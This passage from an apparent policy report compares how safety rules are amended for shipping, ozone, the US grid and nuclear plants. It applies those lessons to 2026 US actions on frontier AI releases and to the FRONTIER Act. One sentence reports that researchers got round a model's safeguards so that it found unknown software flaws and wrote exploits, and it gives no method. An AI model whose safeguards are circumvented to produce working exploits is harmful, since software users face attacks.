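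When an American company's employee in Canada sends Fable a question, Anthropic needs a licence under the letter, although under the three earlier opinions it exports nothing when the model answers. The department had thus reinterpreted its rules without amending their text, and the opinions were still on its website at the end of June. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it had none.

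The requirement lasted 18 days. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). One of Anthropic's customers had already sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lifting the requirement did not resolve that question, and the department could try to apply the same interpretation to another developer.

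OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a softer restriction. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it had shown the new models' capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, would first release the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In the announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it helped to develop a repeatable process for later releases. The arrangement resembles the third step of the executive order, but the framework for that step was not due for another five weeks, so the restriction rested on a request made for this release. The administration later approved GPT-5.6, as Transformer reports, although no known law required this approval and the administration published no criteria for granting it.

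### Security, speed and motive

The government's best argument for discretion is that some dangers need an immediate response. Public reports suggested that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let it discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. If that was right, a public consultation lasting months would have been too slow to help. Secrecy also has a purpose, because attackers could learn from published benchmarks which abilities officials look for, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold.

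These reasons justify secret test questions and quick temporary orders better than they justify a secret procedure. An attacker learns little from knowing who sets a threshold, how much notice developers get, or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Protect Democracy requested roughly this information when it sued four agencies on 1 September, and it excluded the classified benchmarks. The White House had already confirmed that the framework was unclassified, but an official told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". At the end of October the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

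An unwritten standard hurts developers mainly because they cannot plan around it. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has spent the training budget and may have promised the model to customers, which weakens its bargaining position if officials make new demands. With a published rule, even a strict one, the developer could at least schedule a review or design the model differently. Companies outside the August meeting may also have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes, while their larger rivals know at least roughly what officials want.

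Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. In its response to the June letter, quoted in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the order a probable "misunderstanding" and asked for a statutory process. Bills in Congress would create one. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could improve the process more quickly under existing law by publishing a control in a holding category for new technologies, with technical parameters that apply to every developer.

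The public could also lose out, because officials who can restrict a model without giving reasons can also approve one that way. While CAISI's findings stay private, outsiders cannot check whether an approval was sensible.

The officials' motives are much less certain than their actions. Transformer attributes the Anthropic decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. It reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier but had little effect on the outcome. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, so retaliation is conceivable. But the government also restricted OpenAI's release two weeks later and lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models soon after, which fits a security explanation at least as well. The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI agreed to the request because it had just seen what happened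 to Anthropic, but no public document shows this.

The White House did publish its next agreement with developers. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined the president in signing an accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside assessments and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices, so they will write much of the detail themselves. According to AP, the administration had not explained by November how it would monitor any of these commitments.

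### The four questions for the federal arrangements

1. Who may propose a change? The White House and the agencies can change the framework, the benchmarks or their own interpretation of export law. Three large developers commented on the draft framework, and CAISI renegotiated its agreements with two of them.
2. Who can block it? No developer can veto a new benchmark or framework, though each can refuse to take part. A court could strike down a licence requirement, but the one in June ended after 18 days.
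3. How long does it take? There is no minimum. Officials had 60 days to write the framework, while Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes to comply with the licence letter.
4. What applies if there is no agreement? On paper, the developer skips the review and releases its model. In practice it also has to consider that the Commerce Department may demand an export licence under an interpretation it has not yet announced.

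## Four amendment procedures from outside AI

Unlike the American arrangements for testing AI, the safety rules for merchant shipping, ozone-damaging chemicals, the American power grid and American nuclear plants each have a fixed amendment procedure. Each procedure has been used for about two decades or more, which is long enough to see where it works and where it fails.

### Shipping: silence counts as consent

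The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for building, equipping and operating merchant ships. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to *Conventions*, an explanation by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Many governments had presumably voted for these amendments but never completed the domestic steps needed to accept them.

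The 1974 version reversed the default. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces Article VIII, which takes a technical amendment through four steps:

1. A government proposes the amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by a two-thirds majority of the member governments present and voting. At least a third of all member governments must be present.
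3. Governments have two years to object, or another period of at least one year if the committee chooses one. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every government that did not object.

Lawyers call this tacit acceptance. Amendments to the treaty's articles or its first chapter still need express acceptance by two thirds of the governments.

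A government can opt out of an amendment by objecting, but other governments then no longer have to recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. This could cause those ships trouble in foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year and keep that recognition.

A recent amendment deals with shipping containers lost overboard, which endanger other ships. A ship's master must now report them to nearby ships, the nearest coastal state and the state where the ship is registered (IMO, *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*, 2026). The committee adopted the amendment on 23 May 2024 (Hong Kong Marine Department, *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, 2024), and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just over 19 months later.

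Under tacit acceptance, a government that wants to stop an adopted change has to act by a deadline, so delay gives less of an advantage to those who prefer the old text. Article VIII also protects shipowners against hold-up, because changes to a ship's structure apply only to ships whose construction begins after the amendment takes effect, unless the amendment provides otherwise.

To give the industry even more certainty, the committee agreed in IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) that amendments should take effect only once every four years, starting in January 2020, except in cases such as a serious accident that is likely to happen again. An amendment adopted 17 months before one of these dates misses the 18-month minimum, so it takes effect on the next date, 65 months after adoption. The container rule nevertheless took effect in 2026,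 halfway between two of the dates, so the committee does not treat its timetable as binding.

Agreement at the IMO does not guarantee that a rule has force in national law. British regulations refer to SOLAS in wording meant to bring in future amendments automatically. Weeks before the container rule took effect, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency acknowledged in *MIN 728 (M+F) Upcoming SOLAS chapter V amendment* (2025) that this wording did not capture it. The agency expected to have new regulations in force by the end of 2026, almost a year late.

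A dispute over climate rules exposed a more serious weakness. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would make large ships pay for emissions above set limits. The framework would amend MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, which has a similar amendment procedure. According to IMO, two thirds of the parties voting must adopt an amendment, governments then have at least ten months to object, and the amendment takes effect six months after that.

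When members met to adopt the framework in October 2025, some proposed using MARPOL's alternative procedure, under which governments must accept a change explicitly. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association, explains that the draft's fixed dates were based on tacit acceptance. Explicit acceptance would have made the starting date uncertain and probably much later, if the framework took effect at all. Members never voted on this question because the meeting was adjourned for a year on a motion from Saudi Arabia.

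The argument about procedure continued in February 2026, when a US official warned that the IMO's future was in danger if it took decisions without "explicit acceptance", according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026). In early December governments again failed to adopt the framework. They approved a weaker outline for further talks in April, and the measures can now start in 2029 at the earliest, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). An observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) counted Panama and Liberia among the opponents. Both have very large ship registries, so their opposition would matter under the tonnage test even if two thirds of the governments voted for the framework.

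Tacit acceptance therefore helps governments complete changes that most of them already want, but it can't produce a majority. When a change is expensive enough, its opponents may challenge the amendment rule as well as the amendment.

The 21 companies that signed the whole EU Code could in principle adopt the same rule. An update would then bind every signatory that stayed silent, and eight objections would stop it. The rule would probably make less difference than it did in shipping, because tacit acceptance is most useful when many parties are indifferent or slow. AI developers have staff who follow every draft and would object in time to anything they disliked. If the drafters also copied the tonnage test by weighting objections by training compute, two or three of the largest developers might be able to block an update on their own.

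### Ozone: a vote for old chemicals, a treaty for new ones

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits how much of certain chemicals each country may produce and consume. Its parties can change the limits on chemicals the treaty already lists through an "adjustment", which binds all of them. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

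An adjustment starts with expert panels, which assess the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years. The treaty's secretariat then sends any proposals to all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on them. The parties must try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. It takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties, unless they choose another date.

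Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote on an adjustment, and all the developing countries and 15 of the developed ones support it. It receives 125 of 150 votes, well over two thirds, but fails because it needs the support of at least 21 developed countries. Under the original treaty, the two thirds had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users a veto. An amendment agreed in 1990, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The parties had to use the slow amendment procedure to change the rules of the fast adjustment procedure.

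The parties used the fast procedure in September 2007 for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), chemicals that industry had adopted as less harmful substitutes for older refrigerants. Production was rising in developing countries, partly because a climate treaty had unintentionally encouraged it. The parties agreed to phase HCFCs out sooner, and the decision became binding on all of them less than eight months later, on 14 May 2008 (IISD, 2008). IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, recorded at the meeting that China had "complex emotions" about the decision because of its economic cost, but China was still bound by it.

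That decision illustrates a problem for any rule that bases limits on past behaviour. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I*, the text of the decision, bases developing countries' limits on their average levels in 2009 and 2010. Those years were still in the future when the parties voted, so a country that produced more HCFCs in them would be allowed to produce more later. An AI rule that based each developer's limit on its own compute use next year would similarly tempt developers to use more compute that year.

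The treaty's amendments have been much slower. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many ozone-damaging chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, two island states proposed controlling them. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reports that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it ten years after its adoption.

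The adjustment procedure solves a commitment problem among the countries. Each would be more willing to phase out a chemical early if it knew the others would have to follow, and a binding vote gives it that assurance. Countries accepted the risk of being outvoted partly because they knew from the start which chemicals the parties could restrict further, though not how far. The treaty also discourages withdrawal. A country may leave after giving a year's notice, but the remaining parties restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties. By contrast, a developer that leaves the EU Code faces closer supervision but can still sell its models in Europe.

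The known weakness of the fast procedure is that it works only for dangers already on the list. The Commission's power to move the AI Act's 10^25 threshold resembles an adjustment and, like one, works fairly well on paper because everyone knows which number may change. But many worries about AI concern abilities that no one listed in advance. If a new kind of risk always needs a new treaty or statute, the fast procedure could keep a threshold up to date without covering the main danger.

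### Electricity: industry drafts, the regulator sends back

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. At the time, the reliability rules for the American grid were voluntary. Congress made them binding in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section divides responsibility for the rules between an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and a regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

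NERC writes the standards. Traditionally, a team of engineers drafts a text, invites comments and puts it to a vote of registered participants, whom NERC sorts into segments such as transmission owners, power producers, large customers and government bodies. The text needs two thirds of a vote weighted by segment. NERC's board then adopts it and files it with FERC, which has three powers:

- It can approve the standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not on how the standard affects competition.
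- If it disapproves of all or part of the standard, it must return it to NERC, which lawyers call a remand. FERC cannot rewrite the text itself.
- On its own initiative or after a complaint, it can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter.

Companies must comply only with standards that FERC has approved. Violations can cost them more than $1 million a day.

The procedure can move quickly when FERC insists. In April 2013 gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. On 7 March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard on physical security. NERC filed one in May, and FERC approved it on 20 November, eight and a half months after its order. The standard covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC objected that "widespread" was undefined and that companies might interpret it in a way that left out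 important sites. To prevent this, it ordered NERC to remove the word, which NERC did the following year.

NERC has a separate procedure for reinterpretation, in which an organisation that a standard affects can ask for a formal interpretation. A drafting team writes an answer, which may explain the existing words but may not add a requirement or fill a gap. The answer then needs an industry vote, the board's approval and then FERC's. NERC attaches it to the standard and adds a letter to the version number, and the interpretation applies until a later revision replaces it. A change in meaning therefore needs nearly the same consent as a change in the text. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, stated its position on competitor clauses at a single meeting.

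Formal interpretations are slow, however, and NERC also issues guidance to its auditors without a vote. Some reinterpretation probably happens there.

This division of labour, the draft-and-remand model, addresses concerns on both sides. Companies worry that a regulator will write rules that do not work in practice, or will keep changing them after the companies have paid for equipment. The regulator worries that an industry writing its own rules will demand too little of itself. Under section 215, the companies draft the standards, but only FERC can give them legal force, and FERC can put a subject on the agenda that the companies would prefer to avoid.

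The weakness is that the people who must pay for a standard also vote on it. After a freeze in February 2011 shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states, federal and NERC staff recommended better preparation for winter. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut power to more than four million Texas customers and killed more than 200 people. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather requirements for generators that August, ten years after the recommendation. FERC shares the blame, because it could have ordered a standard at any time in between.

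An industry vote can also block a standard that FERC has ordered, which might have left FERC's power to order a draft with little effect. In 2010 FERC told NERC to fix this, and NERC gave its board special powers to proceed after a failed vote. The board first used them in August 2024, after participants rejected a standard requiring wind, solar and battery plants to stay connected during grid disturbances. A revised text passed a new vote that October, just in time for FERC's deadline.

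Draft-and-remand depends on an industry body whose members want a common standard. Power companies have a direct interest in each other's behaviour because they share one physical network, and a careless company can black out its neighbours. AI developers have a weaker version of this interest. A disaster caused by one developer could lead to harsh regulation of all of them, but until then a careless rival harms the others mainly by taking their customers. A drafting body made up of leading developers could also write tests that suit their own models and burden newcomers. Congress presumably had this kind of danger in mind when it told FERC not to defer to NERC on competition.

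The September 2026 White House accord has only half of this design, because its published terms give no regulator the power to return the companies' drafts or order new ones.

### Nuclear power: the regulator must justify new demands

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants, which can run for 60 years or more. Its backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations, limits what it can require of a plant it has already approved. The NRC gave the rule its modern form in 1985 and rewrote it in 1988, after a court found the earlier text unclear about when it could consider costs.

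A backfit is a required change to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organisation needed to run it. The change may come from a new regulation, or from a new or changed staff position interpreting an existing one. The agency therefore cannot avoid the backfit rule by reinterpreting a regulation instead of amending it.

Before it imposes a backfit, the NRC must normally show in a documented analysis that the change would bring a substantial increase in overall protection and that this increase justifies the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new equipment would cut the yearly chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000. The accident would do $10 billion of damage, and the plant has 20 years left to run. Ignoring discounting, the expected benefit is

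10⁻⁵ × $10 billion × 20 = $2 million

If the increase in protection is substantial, the NRC could require equipment that costs $1 million but would struggle to justify equipment that costs $5 million.

The NRC does not need this analysis when a plant breaks its licence, an existing rule or its own written commitments; when the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public; or when the Commission defines or redefines what counts as adequate. Where adequate protection is at stake, the NRC must require the change whatever it costs.

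A dispute over two Illinois plants, Byron and Braidwood, tested the part on interpretation. In October 2015 NRC staff told their owner, Exelon, that its analysis of certain accidents did not comply with existing rules, because the company had not shown that some safety valves could handle water as well as steam. The staff called this a matter of compliance, so they did not compare costs and benefits. But the NRC had accepted Exelon's approach in 2001 and 2004. Exelon appealed, and in September 2016 the agency's most senior staff official ruled in the company's favour. He found that the staff had adopted a new view of what the rules required, so the exception for compliance did not apply. The staff could still have sought the change, but only by justifying it as a backfit.

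The backfit rule is the most direct of the four answers to hold-up, to which reactor owners are especially exposed because they cannot move their reactors. The regulator can still make new demands, but it must spend staff time and gather evidence to justify each one.

It works less well when the evidence is poor. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, NRC staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of about 30 American reactors of similar design. The benefits they could quantify were smaller than the costs, so they relied partly on arguments they could not quantify. The Commission ordered stronger vents in 2013 without requiring filters, and in 2015 it ended work on a rule that might have required them. This may have been the right decision. But estimates for very rare disasters are uncertain, and when the regulator has to prove its case, that uncertainty makes it harder to require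 changes to existing plants.

The exceptions create the opposite problem. The Commission decides what "adequate" protection means, so it can avoid the cost test by raising that level, although it must give its reasons in writing. The rule itself can also be amended. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months and to set strict limits on design changes once construction begins. That would strengthen the protection for owners, but a later president could seek to weaken it.

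### Changing an interpretation under ordinary US law

Most American agencies have no backfit rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it. The Act exempts interpretive rules, which explain how an agency reads an existing law or regulation and do not have the force of law.

In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can change its interpretation of its own regulation without inviting public comment. The Labor Department had told employers in 2006 that typical mortgage-loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, then announced the opposite in 2010 without inviting comments. An appeals court in Washington had held since 1997 that an agency needed public comment before it significantly changed a settled interpretation of its own regulation.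 The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that doctrine, reasoning that an agency doesn't need public comment to issue an interpretation in the first place.

The Court left companies some protection. An agency must give a fuller explanation when it reverses a position that others have seriously relied on, and a court can strike down an arbitrary reversal. But the agency has to explain the reversal only if someone sues, while the NRC must do its analysis before it acts.

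Two later decisions reduced the weight of agencies' interpretations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a case about a veteran's disability benefits, the Court limited when judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation. Judges should defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after they have tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgement. A new reading that unfairly surprises the people it affects generally earns no deference.

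*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned the interpretation of statutes. Fishing companies objected to paying for the observers they had to carry on board. The Court overruled *Chevron*, a precedent under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently. If Congress has clearly given the agency discretion, for example to define a term, the judge checks only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion.

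Suppose a federal law covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations but does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data. In 2027 an agency publishes guidance that excludes this compute, and a developer plans its next model accordingly. In 2029 new officials decide to include it. Under *Perez* they can announce this change without asking for public comment. Under *Loper Bright* a court hearing a challenge will interpret the law itself, and may reject the 2029 interpretation or conclude that the 2027 one was wrong.

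Neither side can rely on the guidance, because the agency can withdraw it at any time and can't promise that a court will uphold it. An explicit delegation from Congress is therefore more valuable. If Congress wrote that training compute is counted "as the agency defines by regulation", the agency would have firm authority to update the definition, but it would have to consult the public each time. Congress could also copy the backfit rule and require the agency to justify any change of interpretation that burdens models already in training.

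Even these limited protections would have helped Anthropic little in June 2026. The 2018 export-control statute exempts most actions taken under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the Act's rules on public comment and court review. A company can still argue that officials acted outside their powers altogether, as one of Anthropic's customers did.

### Whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI

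These procedures work in fields with a manageable number of parties, measurable quantities, technology that changes slowly and regulators who understand it. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

The comparison with nuclear regulation probably works best on the number of parties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows from nuclear regulation because training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive facilities. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the world's 5 to 10 biggest companies. The AI chip supply chain is even narrower than the nuclear one. Each sensitive product on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

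Belfield acknowledges that this comparison assumes progress will keep depending on more computing power. The case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training over many small sites. The number of parties also grows quickly below the frontier. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can modify it, and no treaty body could count those people or collect their objections.

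Risk is harder to measure for AI than for ozone. A country can weigh its output of a refrigerant and multiply it by a published figure for how much ozone each tonne destroys. Developers can estimate the compute used to train a model, but that indicates only roughly what the model can do. Tests of dangerous abilities get closer to the risk, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and says there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation. The report also advises California to allow for replacing a metric as well as updating its value. Under the Montreal Protocol's fast procedure, parties can vote to adjust a limit or the figure for a chemical's effect on ozone, but a different kind of control would probably need an amendment.

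Poor measurement would do the most damage to the backfit test. In the earlier example, the NRC needed to know that new equipment would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000 a year. If that estimate were ten times too high, the true benefit would be $200,000, and if it were ten times too low, $20 million. Nobody can currently estimate to within a factor of ten how much an extra safeguard reduces the chance that a model helps cause a catastrophe. An AI regulator that had to meet the NRC's standard of proof might never be able to tighten anything, so a test meant to protect against hold-up would give developers a veto. A lighter version is more promising, in which the regulator would explain in writing why it had changed its interpretation, what evidence it relied on and what it expected the change to cost.

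AI developers also need less protection of this kind than nuclear plant operators do. A developer may replace a model within months, so a rule that applies only to new models covers most of the market fairly soon. Data centres last longer and cost far more, but a data centre that can no longer train a particular model can usually train or run another.

AI is changing faster than the older fields these procedures come from. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations, and notes that another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. If that growth were steady, the largest training runs would grow about eightfold in the 19 months that the container rule took from adoption to effect. A fixed compute threshold would be badly out of date before it applied. The parties could allow for this by adopting a schedule, such as a threshold that doubles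 every year unless they vote to stop it. That would combine the SOLAS default with the Montreal Protocol's dated steps. But a schedule cannot account for new dangerous abilities, because people cannot predict when they will arrive.

Governments could do more about expertise than about the other conditions. Draft-and-remand requires a regulator that can recognise a weak draft, as FERC did with the word "widespread". The NRC has more than 2,000 employees and decades of records from operating plants. A body as small as the EU's team of 36 or the American testing centre would have to accept most of what developers drafted, or return drafts without being able to explain what was wrong with them. Higher pay, more staff and access to unreleased models would help. Belfield suggests borrowing another practice from nuclear regulation, the safety case, in which a developer must argue in a structured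 document that a planned training run is acceptably safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but officials still need to be able to spot the flaw in a bad argument.

### The four questions for the older regimes

| | SOLAS | Montreal Protocol adjustments | US grid standards | US nuclear backfits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change? | Any member government | Any party | Anyone may ask NERC for one; FERC can order one | NRC staff or the Commission |
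| Who can block it? | More than a third of the governments voting on adoption; later, more than a third of all members, or objectors with half of world tonnage | More than a third of the parties voting, or half of either group of countries | The industry vote, unless NERC's board gets round it; FERC | The Commission; a plant's owner can only appeal or sue |
| How long does it take? | At least 18 months from adoption | Under eight months from the vote in the HCFC case | Eight and a half months from FERC's order in the substation case; no overall limit | No fixed period |
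| What applies if there is no agreement? | The old text; after adoption, silence counts as consent | The old limits | The old standard, or none | The plant's existing requirements, unless adequate protection demands more |

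## Proposals of 2026 for revising federal AI safety rules

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so federal officials still rely on voluntary agreements and an unpublished framework. In 2026, legislators and AI companies proposed several ways to write federal rules and keep them current. Some resemble the older procedures for ozone and electricity, while others are new, such as having private verifiers update their own tests or tying limits to a model's measured ability.

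### What officials could change under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Like the state laws it would override, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules after inviting public comment.

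| Rule | Who sets it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for company frameworks | Under Secretary | Review at least yearly; may become stricter or looser |
| Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Congress, in the bill | Under Secretary reviews them at least every two years, and may only raise them |
| Which changes to a framework are "material" | Under Secretary | New regulation |
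| Methods for judging a developer's safety | Licensed private verifiers | Each verifier keeps its own methods current or loses its licence |

The federal minimum requirements would fix the main weakness of California's law, since a developer could no longer lower its own standards below them.

The power over thresholds is less balanced. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms when setting them. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2027, and better algorithms halve that figure a year later. The 2028 version would take 6 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, so Congress would have to pass another law.

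The restriction protects small developers, because no official could bring them under the law by regulation. A higher threshold would also take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later duties. But the rules could become stricter only for developers they already cover, and changing the thresholds could only reduce the number of those developers.

### The idea behind outside verifiers

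The bill's use of licensed verifiers resembles "regulatory markets," a 2019 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper ways to meet the government's targets.

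Under this approach, the government decides how much risk is acceptable, which should change slowly, and private regulators decide how to test for it, which has to change fast. A private regulator could replace an outdated test for biological risks without waiting for a new regulation. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing one testing method in law.

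Under the bill, a developer must hire a licensed verifier if it has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. To get a licence, a verifier submits a plan that describes its tests and how it will update them. The verifier assesses the developer at least every six months and sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If new evidence shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must report this within seven days. A standard could therefore require more of a developer within weeks, without a change in regulation.

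Verifiers would also gain a lot of power to interpret the law. They must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. A verifier that puts the chance of disaster at 0.5 per cent would expect $5 billion of harm and approve, while one that puts it at 2 per cent would expect $20 billion and object. Risk estimates can easily differ by a factor of four, so the choice of verifier could decide the result.

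### Why bounties do not keep regulators vigilant

Private regulators need a reason to look hard for problems. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this by extending the race model from Han and colleagues' work on voluntary commitments. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good tests. Companies see the choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Regulators with good tests catch some of the unsafe companies and slow them down, while those without catch none.

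Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch could fail to reward good tests. Such tests also deter companies from being unsafe, so a regulator whose tests work well may find nobody to catch and earn nothing.

The table shows the problem for a company that behaves safely only under good supervision. Good tests cost a regulator 1, as in the model. The government pays 3 for each company, an invented figure.

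| Payment rule | Regulator with good tests | Regulator without them |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Bounty: pay 3 for catching an unsafe company | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Pay 3 unless the regulator missed unsafe behaviour | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |

Only the last rule, which rewards a regulator for having safe clients, makes good tests worthwhile. Bova and colleagues call it a Vigilant Incentive. They advise against overly generous payments, because strict supervision can also slow companies whose work carries little risk.

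The remedy works only if someone discovers what regulators miss. If the government discovers only a share d of the misses, a careless regulator still earns 3(1 − d) on average. Testing well earns more only if 2 > 3(1 − d), so d must be more than a third. Private regulators therefore can't replace public expertise, and Bova and colleagues stress that the government must keep a strong capacity to monitor the market.

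The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules come close to a Vigilant Incentive. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified lacks adequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings, which should increase the share of missed problems that are discovered.

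The bill still has some gaps. Verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main penalty would be the loss of future fees. Very few developers are big enough to need a verifier, so there may be only a few verifiers, and an official might hesitate to close one if no other could take over its work. The bill would fine developers that fail to respond to a verifier's recommendations, but it sets no clear penalty for those that respond and then leave the problem unfixed.

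Developers would also choose their own verifiers, so they could look for lenient ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers still choose some verifiers but that the government eventually assign one for each type of risk, which would limit shopping for lenient ones. Verifiers would also contribute what they learn to each new round of federal standards.

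### An override of state law that expires

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have overridden state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the override would then have ended unless Congress renewed it.

Such an expiry clause, or sunset, shifts the benefit of delay to the override's opponents, because its supporters would have to get a renewal through both chambers and past the president. If the draft had become law in July 2027, the yearly audits that Illinois requires from January 2028 would probably have been unenforceable until July 2030 and would then have applied in full.

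The clause would also have helped keep federal rules current. Only the override had an end date, so when it expired, developers would have lost their protection from state laws but kept their federal duties. As the date approached, they would have had reason to accept stricter federal rules in exchange for a renewal. But a developer planning for 2030 would not have known which rules it would face.

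A sunset does not guarantee a serious review, because Congress can renew a law without reconsidering it. The June *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office notes that the June draft would have extended until 2035 a cybersecurity law that was due to expire in 2025.

The July bill, which has no sunset clause, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this is narrower than the June draft's blanket override. The word "new" could cause disputes, since a court might read it as exempting laws that states have already passed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office rejects that reading and names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

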